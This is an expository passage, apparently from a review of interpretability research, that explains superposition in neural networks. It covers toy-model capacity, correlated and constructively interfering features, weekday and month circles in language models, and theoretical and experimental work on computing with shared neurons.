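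The capacity limit explains much of this. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and in nearly all conditions the capacities added up to almost exactly m. In the proof above, equality requires each feature to lie along axes that share a single value of λ. Features with different values of λ are therefore perpendicular, and the layer splits into groups of features that each spread evenly over their own subspace. If g features of equal length share r dimensions, each has capacity r/g. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved this structure in 2022. This structure does not determine the sizes of the groups, since a single group filling the whole layer would also satisfy it.

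Elhage and colleagues wrote that the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that they were at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Two of those colleagues, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, reported in a follow-up comment that the shapes often become cleaner when more features compete for the space and when training lasts longer.

In larger toy models, the exact arrangement of feature directions seems to matter little for the loss. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained models with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. They predicted the loss and the number of stored features with a formula that treats interference as random noise and ignores the detailed arrangement of the directions. The predictions were close to the results of training.

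In the same runs, narrow layers stored some features and dropped others, even though the features were identical. The stored features had directions of nearly equal length, while the dropped ones had lengths near zero. The number of stored features always exceeded m and grew steadily as the layer widened, until the network stored them all. The width needed to store every feature grows in proportion to dp × log(1/p), as does the compressed-sensing limit in the previous section. A single feature may therefore switch abruptly between being dropped and stored while the layer as a whole changes gradually.

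Features that are active more often receive more space. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon with p = 0.05 and changed the activation probability of one feature. The other directions moved away from it when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the fifth feature. Guo and colleagues found the same tendency at scale, with frequent features taking up more of the space and the rarest being stored last.

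### When half a dimension is worth having

We can treat capacity as a budget of m units, one per dimension. The best way to divide it depends on how much the loss falls when a feature receives a little more. If each increment of capacity helps less than the one before, it is best to spread capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if even its last increment reduces the loss by more than this common amount, and no capacity if even its first increment reduces the loss by less. If instead each increment helps more than the one before, splitting a dimension is wasteful, and every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

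Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a different small network. Its inputs are independent features xᵢ with mean 0 and variance 1, and its target is a single number, y = Σ aᵢxᵢ², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network computes h = Wx, squares each of the m entries, and adds up the results and a bias. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

(k − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over i ≠ j.

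Here k is the kurtosis of the features, the average of xᵢ⁴ when the variance is 1. It measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large values, and is 3 for a normal distribution. When kurtosis is high, getting each feature's own contribution right matters more than avoiding interference.

For a given capacity, the interference term for feature i is 2‖wᵢ‖⁴(1/Cᵢ − 1), so the loss splits into one part per feature. With the best length for wᵢ, that part is

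Lᵢ = 2aᵢ²(k − 1)(1 − Cᵢ) / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ).

If k = 3, this is a straight line, and every bit of capacity is worth the same. If k is above 3, the loss falls steeply at first and then levels off, which favours sharing. If k is below 3, the opposite happens. For two features of importance 1 and a single dimension, the totals are:

| Kurtosis k | Half a dimension each | One feature stored, one dropped |
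|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 8 |

Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, its kurtosis is 1/p times that of its nonzero values. Nonzero values distributed uniformly around zero give a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. Normally distributed values give 3/p, which exceeds 3 for every p below 1. How sparse a feature must be for sharing to help therefore depends on how its nonzero values are distributed.

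The threshold of 3 holds for this quadratic network and its loss, and we should not expect the same number in a network that has to reconstruct each feature. But Scherlis and colleagues found a similar overall pattern when they trained both kinds of network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) activations. Dense features were either dropped or given a full dimension, while sparse features could share dimensions.

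The toy model of Elhage and colleagues also differs from the quadratic network. It has a large region in which capacity stays near 1/2. With six features in three dimensions, it makes a feature share space with others even when that feature is orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which the quadratic network does not do. The quadratic network also puts all its shared features into one large group, which is harder to interpret than small groups. With small groups, we can choose axes on which each neuron responds to only a few features, but in a large group every choice of axes mixes many features.

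### What a forced orthogonal code loses

If we require all stored features to have orthogonal directions, every capacity must be 0 or 1. How much this costs depends on the importance of the dropped features, as an example with four features, two dimensions and k = 9 in the quadratic network shows:

| Importance aᵢ | Best capacity | Loss | Capacity in the best orthogonal code | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
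| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.6 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Total | 2 | 3.52 | 2 | 8.32 |

The requirement makes no difference to the most important feature, which already has its own dimension, or to the least important one, which is not worth storing either way. All the extra loss comes from the two features in the middle. One gains half a dimension, but the other is no longer stored, and the total loss more than doubles.

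For the ReLU toy model, Guo and colleagues show that an orthogonal code is never optimal when there are more features than dimensions and the features are independent and sparse enough. They take a feature that the orthogonal code drops and store it in the direction opposite a feature that already has a dimension. The benefit is proportional to p, while the added error is proportional only to p². By the loss formulas at the start of this section, this change lowers the loss at p = 0.05 whenever the dropped feature is more than about 3% as important as the feature it is paired with.

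We can apply this to the earlier setting of 20 features in 5 dimensions, with importance 0.7ⁱ. An orthogonal code stores features 1 to 5 and has a loss of about 0.0063 at p = 0.05. Putting feature 6 opposite feature 5, feature 7 opposite feature 4, and so on up to feature 10 opposite feature 1 reduces the loss to about 0.0020. The orthogonal code omits features 6 to 10 to avoid rare errors in the first five. At p = 0.6, the same formulas give the orthogonal code a lower loss for every pair, so forcing the directions apart would not increase the loss compared with pairing them.

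## When related concepts overlap on purpose

The examples so far mostly assumed that features occur independently. In that case, the presence of one feature carries no information about another, and overlap lets a network store more features but makes the readings less accurate. But concepts in real data come in groups. A text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and a picture that shows fur probably shows ears too. For features like these, overlap can make the readings more accurate.

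### Two features that usually occur together

This example again has two on/off features in a layer with one dimension. Each is on with probability p = 0.1, and both are on with probability q. If they were independent, q would be p² = 0.01. In this example q is 0.08, so when one feature is on, the other is also on 80% of the time.

We can reuse three codes from the second section. The shared direction, W = [1/√2, 1/√2], has a squared error of 1/2 when exactly one feature is on. This now happens with probability 2(p − q), so the expected loss is p − q. The opposite pair, W = [1, −1], fails only when both features are on, and its expected loss is 2q. Storing one feature and dropping the other still has an expected loss of p(1 − p).

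| Code | Usually together (q = 0.08) | Independent (q = 0.01) | Never together (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Opposite directions | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| One stored, one dropped | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Sharing a direction beats dropping a feature when q is above p², that is, when the correlation is positive. Sharing beats the opposite pair when q is above p/3. Adding the best bias to the opposite pair lowers its loss in the first column only slightly, from 0.16 to about 0.147.

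In the shared code, each direction has a squared length of 1/2, and their overlap is also 1/2. When both features are on, each contributes half of its own reading, and the other feature contributes the rest.

Now suppose we add a penalty on (w₁ · w₂)² strong enough to force the overlap to zero. In one dimension, this is possible only if one of the directions has length zero, so the network has to drop a feature and the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.09. The shared code recorded how many of the two features were on, and lost information only when exactly one was on, because it did not record which. The orthogonal code records the first feature exactly but keeps no information about the second beyond what the first implies.

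Part of the extra loss comes from the toy model's decoder, which cannot use the first feature to predict the second. A decoder that could do so might output 0.8 for the second feature when the first is on and about 0.02 when it is off. This would reduce the loss to about 0.036, still nearly twice the shared code's loss. If the layer had a spare second dimension, the penalty would do no harm, because the network could store both features exactly.

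### What training does with correlated features

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on two kinds of related features. Features in a correlated set are either all zero or all active on a given input, but their strengths when active are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

Models trained to represent two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions placed the members of each pair at right angles, so that features overlapped only with those from the other pair. This reduces interference, because features in the same pair would interfere every time the pair appeared, while features from different pairs interfere only when both pairs are active. With two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, training often produced an octahedron, in which each feature was opposite one from the other set.

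The same thing happened on a larger scale with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Each set formed its own nearly orthogonal basis, so features overlapped substantially only with features from the other set. Elhage and colleagues suggested that, if real networks do this too, researchers could treat inputs on a single topic as nearly free of superposition. They could then analyze those inputs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

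Three correlated pairs do not fit this arrangement in two dimensions, so the trained models placed the two members of each pair side by side, and the six directions formed a hexagon. Independent features do not produce a hexagon in this model. The models placed the two members of each anticorrelated pair in opposite directions, where they never interfere because they are never active together.

If space is even tighter, correlated features merge. The layer stores only their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and ignores the difference, (a − b)/√2. Suppose both features are active together with probability p, and their strengths are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The mean square is p/3 for each feature, 7p/12 for the principal component and p/12 for the difference, so the merged direction keeps seven eighths of the total mean square.

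In the same three pairs, all six features kept separate directions when the activation probability p was below about 0.05. One pair merged when p was between about 0.05 and 0.15, a second had merged by about 0.2, and all three had merged by about 0.25. Above about 0.5, the solution was equivalent to PCA. The solution thus shifted from superposition to PCA as the correlated features became denser, with mixtures in between.

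### Interference that completes a reading

These results do not fully match what researchers have seen in language models, where the directions of related features tend to cluster. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the toy data's simple correlations. If features are correlated only in pairs, merging a pair makes its members indistinguishable. In text, many words vary together in relatively few ways, so a layer can use each word that is present to help reconstruct the others.

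Their argument starts from the usual reading of feature i, which is ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ plus interference. Suppose the features vary in at most m independent ways, even though there are d of them. A linear network with m dimensions can then reconstruct every feature exactly (with a bias to take care of the averages), so the reading must equal fᵢ and

interference = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ.

The interference exactly supplies the part of the signal that the feature's own direction leaves out, as it did in the two-feature example whenever both features were on. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive. In real data the match is only approximate, but a ReLU and a negative bias can partly remove the remaining error.

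Constructive interference also works with smaller weights. If a network stores d features separately and filters out the interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about d. The linear solution is a projection onto m dimensions, so its squared weights add up to m. In the two-feature example, the totals are 2 for the opposite pair and 1 for the shared direction. Weight decay, a training term that penalises the sum of squared weights, therefore favours constructive interference, especially when m is much smaller than d.

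Prieto and colleagues first tested this on twelve synthetic features whose correlations follow a circle, as correlations between the months of the year might. At the smallest widths, the ReLU network arranged the feature directions in the same circle as a linear network. It switched to opposite pairs starting at six dimensions, which is just enough to fit six pairs. At twelve dimensions, it gave every feature its own direction and the circle disappeared.

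### Clusters and circles from word counts

For a more realistic test, they took the 10,000 most frequent words in text from Wikipedia, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which of these words occur in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network is the ReLU toy model from the earlier sections. The features are known exactly, as in the synthetic experiments, but their correlations come from real text.

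With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the network was trained with weight decay, as expected from the argument about weights. The directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, and PCA on the word lists gives the same circle without any network.

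"Christmas" shows how the two ways of handling interference can work together. If it is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs it at a strength of only about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" supply much of the rest, and the other active words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out texts that contained "Christmas". When related words appear without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel. However, the network reconstructs "Christmas" poorly in unusual contexts because it relies on the words that usually appear with it.

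Words can form meaningful clusters even when the network stores them inaccurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 did so because the network had captured what they shared with related words but lost most of what set them apart. In one model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could read 522 of the most frequent words with a score of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. Much of the vocabulary was therefore stored non-linearly or poorly, so constructive interference supplements the filtering described earlier.

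The experiment shows that word statistics and limited space are enough to produce these shapes. It is weaker evidence that the same causes produce them in language models, which are trained to predict the next word rather than to reconstruct a list of words. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a month circle in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but they trained it to report which words had already appeared. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

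### Is the week one feature or seven?

The first section mentioned the circle of weekdays as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. This is true only if the circle is a single two-dimensional feature. The strong hypothesis could still hold if each day is an ordinary feature with its own direction and compression has arranged the seven directions in a ring. Both descriptions give identical activations whenever exactly one day is active, so the shape alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

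Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some related concepts form a single multi-dimensional feature. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are not active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be two independent parts of a location. To find irreducible features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and scored each group on approximate versions of the two criteria. In the language model GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups.

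These scores do not rule out seven separate features compressed into a plane. Such features could also look irreducible, because a straight line passes through at most two of seven points on a circle.

Engels and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on the circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, then replaced the circle's two coordinates with those of another day and set the rest of the layer's activations to their average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire layer. The models therefore use the circle in this task. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so a circle can exist without supporting this kind of arithmetic.

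Prieto and colleagues distinguish two origins for such shapes. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "March". Several of these features can form a circle if they are correlated and the network has fewer dimensions than features. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, and two of these can trace a circle or a map without any superposition.

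They demonstrated value coding with a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities from pairs that never repeated, which left no correlations between cities. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two coordinate directions in the city vectors, and to 22% when they removed those directions. By contrast, the month circle in their word-count model comes from which months occur together, and a linear decoder could read the individual months with an R² of 0.98. Twelve words on a flat circle could hardly be that readable, so the circle is only the most visible part of a higher-dimensional arrangement.

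If the weekday circle in a language model represented a continuous quantity, points between two days should mean something. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but reached a different conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

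They then used sentences that ended just before a clock time and moved the day's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the ring.

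Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring at an early layer and measured the effects on later layers and on the output. The effects were small near each of the seven days and large between them, so the response changed in steps. The response was smoother when they moved the activation at a layer near the output, which may explain why earlier work had found a continuous ring. In ordinary web text, the sentence before a weekday shifted the activations for all seven days together. With this shared shift subtracted, the activations formed seven clusters.

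This is good evidence against a continuous weekday variable, at least in the models tested. It fits separate, correlated features better, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the definition used by Engels and colleagues does not require continuity. A simple sum of separate features doesn't fully explain the results either, because two neighbouring days at half strength should add up to a point between them. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences that were ambiguous between two days, the activations mostly stayed in line with one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the ring. The model may have represented only one day, but more weakly. Weekdays are discrete, so these results may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour.

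A penalty on overlap has a similar effect under either description. If the seven directions were all at right angles, every day would be equally far from every other, and the geometry would no longer reflect the order of the week. Some researchers nevertheless add such penalties when training sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues point out that a method designed to find separate directions may count merged correlated features as a failure even when merging them benefits the network.

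### Compression and meaning in language models

Measurements of whole activations in language models show which distinctions survive compression, but not how much of the loss comes from overlapping feature directions. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with classic psychology data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They clustered each model's vectors for the items and scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Scores from each model's best layer averaged about 0.55.

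The models captured distinctions within categories less well. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model that organizes concepts as people do should place "robin" closer to "bird" than it places "penguin". For most models that generate text, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15. BERT, an older and smaller model that reads text in both directions, reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories captured typicality worse than the models' input layers did.

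Shani and colleagues also scored each grouping by the information needed to specify it plus the spread of items within its groups. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. They interpret this to mean that the models compress concepts at the expense of nuance. But the comparison is biased towards the models' clusters, because the clustering method chooses groups with a small spread in the model's own space. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence of lost nuance.

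Better compression did not go with better performance in that study, where the correlation between the grouping score and results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was only −0.20. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) found a clearer relationship with a different measure, the information a model's activations carry about upcoming text divided by the information they carry about the input. A higher ratio means the model has discarded more of what it doesn't need for prediction, and higher ratios went with better results across six benchmarks and six model families.

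Across 47 models, Conklin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between performance and how much information the activations carried about which responses people prefer. The two studies are compatible, since a model can discard input details that don't help it predict text and still keep the distinctions its tasks require. For example, how typical a robin is of birds may matter little for predicting the next word.

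## Computing with shared neurons

In most of the experiments so far, the network only had to store features and return their values. Real networks also compute new features from the ones they receive. For example, one layer might have to detect that a text is both "written in French" and "about football" before a later layer can use the combination.

A network can store two features without being able to compute a new one from them. Suppose x and y are on/off features and the new feature is their AND, which is on only when both are on. For a weighted sum plus a constant to be right for (0, 0), the constant must be zero. To be right for (1, 0) and (0, 1), both weights must be zero too. The sum then gives 0 for (1, 1), where the answer is 1. A single ReLU neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) is right in all four cases.

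A network computes in superposition if it computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. The toy model in the earlier sections could not show this because its decoder has a separate ReLU for every feature.

### The absolute-value network

Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model and still trained it to reconstruct its input. This was a poor test, because the task doesn't need the extra ReLU. If the hidden layer had biases, training made them all positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. They therefore chose a task that requires the ReLU, which was to output the absolute value of every feature:

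h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The encoder W₁ and the decoder W₂ have separate weights, and the loss is again the squared error weighted by importance.

Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of one feature. One responds to positive values, the other to negative values, and the decoder adds their outputs. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

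The main runs had 100 features and 40 neurons, and feature i had importance 0.8ⁱ. Computing an absolute value without sharing takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. Each neuron served a single feature when features were dense. Once features were sparse enough, neurons served several features each, and the network approximated the absolute values of more than 20 features.

At intermediate values of p, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. The neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while some of the others were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its primary feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in language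 models often look similar, with a clear meaning at high activations and an unclear one at low activations.

They also traced how one of these networks limits the damage from sharing. In the pattern they found, one neuron stores two features with unequal weights. For example, it might compute

h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2)

and add h/2 to the first output and 2h to the second. It handles positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂, and other neurons handle the opposite signs. A second neuron inhibits the second output whenever x₁ is positive. Suppose this inhibitor computes ReLU(x₁) and has an output weight of −4:

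| Input | h | First output | Second output without inhibitor | Second output with inhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 | 0 (correct) |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 (should be 0) | 1 | 1 (correct) |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | 5/2 | 5/4 (should be 1) | 5 | 1 (correct) |

The unequal weights make x₁ interfere strongly with the second output, while x₂ interferes only weakly with the first. The inhibitor removes the strong interference. With equal weights, each feature alone would cause an error of 1 in the other's output, and one inhibitor could remove only one of these errors. The unequal weights leave an error of 1/4, or 1/16 when squared.

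An inhibitor stronger than −4 would also work when x₁ is active alone, because the output ReLU turns any negative score into 0. However, the pattern sometimes causes an error when both features are active. If both are 1, the neuron for positive x₂ contributes 1 to the second output, the shared neuron contributes 3 and the inhibitor contributes −4, so the output is 0 instead of 1. The pattern saves a neuron only if the inhibitor helps to compute something else, since two separate neurons could do the same two jobs without error.

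This experiment shows that ordinary training can produce shared computation, but it doesn't measure how much the network gains from sharing. Elhage and colleagues note that the losses at different values of p are not comparable, because changing p changes the task. The 80 features that a network without sharing would drop carry only about 1% of the total importance. The network they traced shared few of its neurons, so its mechanism may not be typical of networks that share heavily.

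### Why computing needs more width than storing

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) compared the widths needed to store d′ on/off features and to compute them. If only a fixed number are active at once, storage takes on the order of log d′ dimensions, in line with the earlier storage bounds. For computation, they considered networks that receive d on/off features and output an ordered list of d′ pairwise ANDs. The architecture is fixed, and its parameters determine which list it computes.

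Their lower bound comes from counting:

1. Two different lists require different parameter settings, because the same setting can't produce both.
2. The same d′ ANDs can appear in d′! different orders, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(d′!) bits, which is on the order of d′ log d′.
3. A network with a fixed number of layers, m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter contains on the order of m² bits.
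4. The width m must therefore be at least on the order of √(d′ log d′).

For a million ANDs (d′ = 10⁶), log₂(d′!) is about 18.5 million bits. A single weight matrix with 8 bits per entry would need a width of at least 1,520 to hold that many. log₂ d′ is only about 20. The gap exists because a stored list of outputs records only which outputs are on, while the weights must also specify which pair of inputs each output depends on.

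The bound still applies when the network is allowed some mistakes. Adler and Shavit considered inputs that switch on exactly one of the requested pairs, and let the network fail on any fixed fraction of them below one half. They counted only lists that differ from one another on more than twice that fraction of the inputs. No single parameter setting can stay within the error limit for two such lists, and there are still enough of these lists to require on the order of d′ log d′ bits. The argument holds for any activation function.

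They also constructed networks that nearly reach this limit, with a width on the order of √d′ × log d′ and a constant number of layers. In the simplest case, where each input feeds only a few ANDs, the construction assigns a random set of neurons to each AND and connects both of the AND's inputs to every neuron in the set. With a bias of −1, these neurons respond only if both inputs are on. The sets overlap, which creates noise that the network needs further steps to remove. The outputs are exact and again in superposition, so another such network can use them as its input.

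This construction assumes that at most two inputs are active. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor on the order of k2ᵏ log d, which grows exponentially with k. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh also found this kind of routing in small networks trained by gradient descent.

### Computing every pair at once

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a single fixed task, computing the ANDs of all d(d − 1)/2 pairs of d features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. Their solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron's activation is then the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none are active.

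We read the AND of features i and j by averaging the activations of all the neurons connected to both. If both features are on, each of these neurons has an activation of at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron responds only if it is also connected to another active feature.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 40,000 neurons, and each neuron is connected to each feature with probability 0.05. About 100 neurons are then connected to any given pair. With three features active, the average readings are:

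| State of the pair | Other active features | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| One on | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Neither on | 3 | 0.007 | 0 |

Because the subsets are random, individual readings vary around these averages, typically by 0.03 or less. A threshold of 1/2 therefore separates the cases well. The 40,000 neurons compute 499,500 ANDs, or about 12 per neuron.

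The advantage grows with d. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error ε, Hänni and colleagues show that the width needed grows only as a power of log d if each feature has its own input. If the inputs are already in superposition, a width of about √d/ε² is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, these results concern very large d. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the factor of log⁸ d in the first bound is about 25 billion (with base-2 logarithms).

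In a deep network, small errors could build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues show that it isn't enough for a threshold to separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, because two features can both be separable in this way while no further ReLU layer makes their AND separable. They therefore require every reading to be within ε of the correct value, and alternate the computing layers with layers that correct errors.

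This result is consistent with Adler and Shavit's lower bound, which applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every possible list. The all-pairs task is one list, so the network's weights don't need to record which list to compute. If the bound did apply, the task's roughly d²/2 outputs would require a width of at least order d, compared with √d here.

For the same reason, the lower bound does not determine how wide a single specialised network must be. Adler and Shavit suggest that it limits how far one can compress a model without losing abilities, but this follows only if the compressed model must still be able to compute any list from the family. The construction by Hänni and colleagues shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

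Wide enough layers with random weights already make all pairwise ANDs readable, which is some evidence that such computation could arise easily. But it also means that if a probe can read an AND from a trained layer, the AND may have been readable before training, and later layers may never use it. Trained networks may also find other solutions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the all-pairs task and reported dense circuits, whereas the random-subset construction connects each neuron to only a small share of the features.

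### The compressed-computation dispute

Three papers, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim, investigated whether one small network computes in superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into simple components. The network takes 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1 and is trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each. It has only 50 ReLU neurons to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

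The network first writes each of the 100 features into a 1,000-dimensional space along a fixed random direction of length 1. The 50 neurons read from this space and add their results to it, and the network reads its outputs along the same 100 directions. The original values stay in the space, so they also reach the output directly. This path, called a residual connection, should supply the x in the target.

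The trained network had a lower squared error than a simple solution that gives 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignores the other 50. It also treated all 100 features about equally. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" and left open whether it was computation in superposition, as it appeared to be, because they suspected that the solution depended too little on sparsity.

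Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found the reason for the low loss in the direct path. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the 100 random directions. The direct path outputs EᵀEx, which would equal x if the directions were orthogonal. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have overlaps of about 0.03 in size, so the path outputs x − Mx, where M = I − EᵀE contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. To reach the target, the neurons must therefore supply

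ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term is a linear mixture of the other features, which nobody had intended to include in the task.

To test whether this term mattered, Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain layer of 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx and varied M. When M = 0, ignoring half of the functions gives a loss per feature, divided by p, of 1/12 (about 0.083), because ReLU(x)² averages 1/6 for an active feature. The trained network did no better than this with sparse inputs and M = 0. When M had random entries, the loss fell as their typical size increased to about 0.03, and then rose again.

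Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing term only helped training find a good solution, which would then work without it. They trained a network with the term, then continued training without it. The loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution.

The extra term makes the task easier, and a linear calculation suggests part of the reason. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the part of the target that a linear map can match is (I/2 + M)x. A linear map through 50 neurons can preserve at most 50 independent directions. If M = 0, all 100 directions are equally large, so the map has to lose half of the total. The M in this network makes some directions larger and others smaller, so the map can keep the largest and lose the smallest. In the trained networks, the neurons did read and write mostly within the 50 directions that M makes largest.

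This explanation is incomplete, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone also beat the simple solution but didn't match the trained network's loss. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation. The network had a lower loss than a baseline without sharing and served every feature, but it did not compute the 100 ReLU functions more efficiently, so a lower loss alone does not show how a network achieved it.

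### A different loss produces a shared code

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct path, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and set p = 0.02. Under squared error, the network again computed half the functions almost perfectly and ignored the rest. They then replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error.

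Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1, but under the fourth power it adds 100 times as much as they do. Ignoring a feature causes large errors whenever it is active and positive, while sharing neurons spreads small errors over many outputs, so a higher exponent favours sharing.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how unevenly the errors were distributed by dividing their standard deviation across features by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. Networks trained with squared error had a ratio of 0.999, while those trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 had ratios between 0.028 and 0.046. The errors were therefore nearly even at every tested exponent above 2, not only at the fourth power.

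In the network trained with the fourth power, every feature has its own set of 5 to 7 neurons. These sets overlap, so that any one neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 of them. The code works as follows:

1. A positive feature activates its own neurons through weights of about 0.34. Its weights to all the other neurons are slightly negative, about −0.02, and the ReLU removes their effect.
2. A negative feature turns its own neurons off, which gives the zero that the target requires.
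3. The decoder reads each output from nearly the same neurons that encode the feature. Another feature that shares one or two of these neurons gets only a weak false signal.

The network also makes every active output too small, by about 19% on average. This reduces the false signals in the many outputs that should be zero, but it causes a moderate error in the few active ones.

After the earlier dispute, a low loss alone would not have established this mechanism. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore moved the activations that one feature produced onto the neurons of another. The strongest output switched to the second feature for every pair of features that used the same number of neurons. They also rebuilt the network from the list of each feature's neurons and three numbers: one weight for a feature's own neurons, one for all other neurons and one scale for the decoder. The rebuilt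 network's loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained one.

The particular choice of neurons matters little. A code designed by hand, with five neurons per feature and little overlap between features, had 1.12 times the trained network's loss, while the simple solution that ignores half of the features had 28 times that loss. These ratios use the fourth power of the error, which penalises ignored features heavily, so the shared code may not also beat the simple solution under squared error.

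Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks. They compared the interference in the best linear reading of all features with the minimum possible for a layer of that size. Training with squared error gave 19 to 32 times this minimum, while training with the fourth power of the error gave 1.0002 times. We would expect the large values if a network barely encodes some of its features. The value near 1 is less informative, because random directions also come within 0.05% of the minimum.

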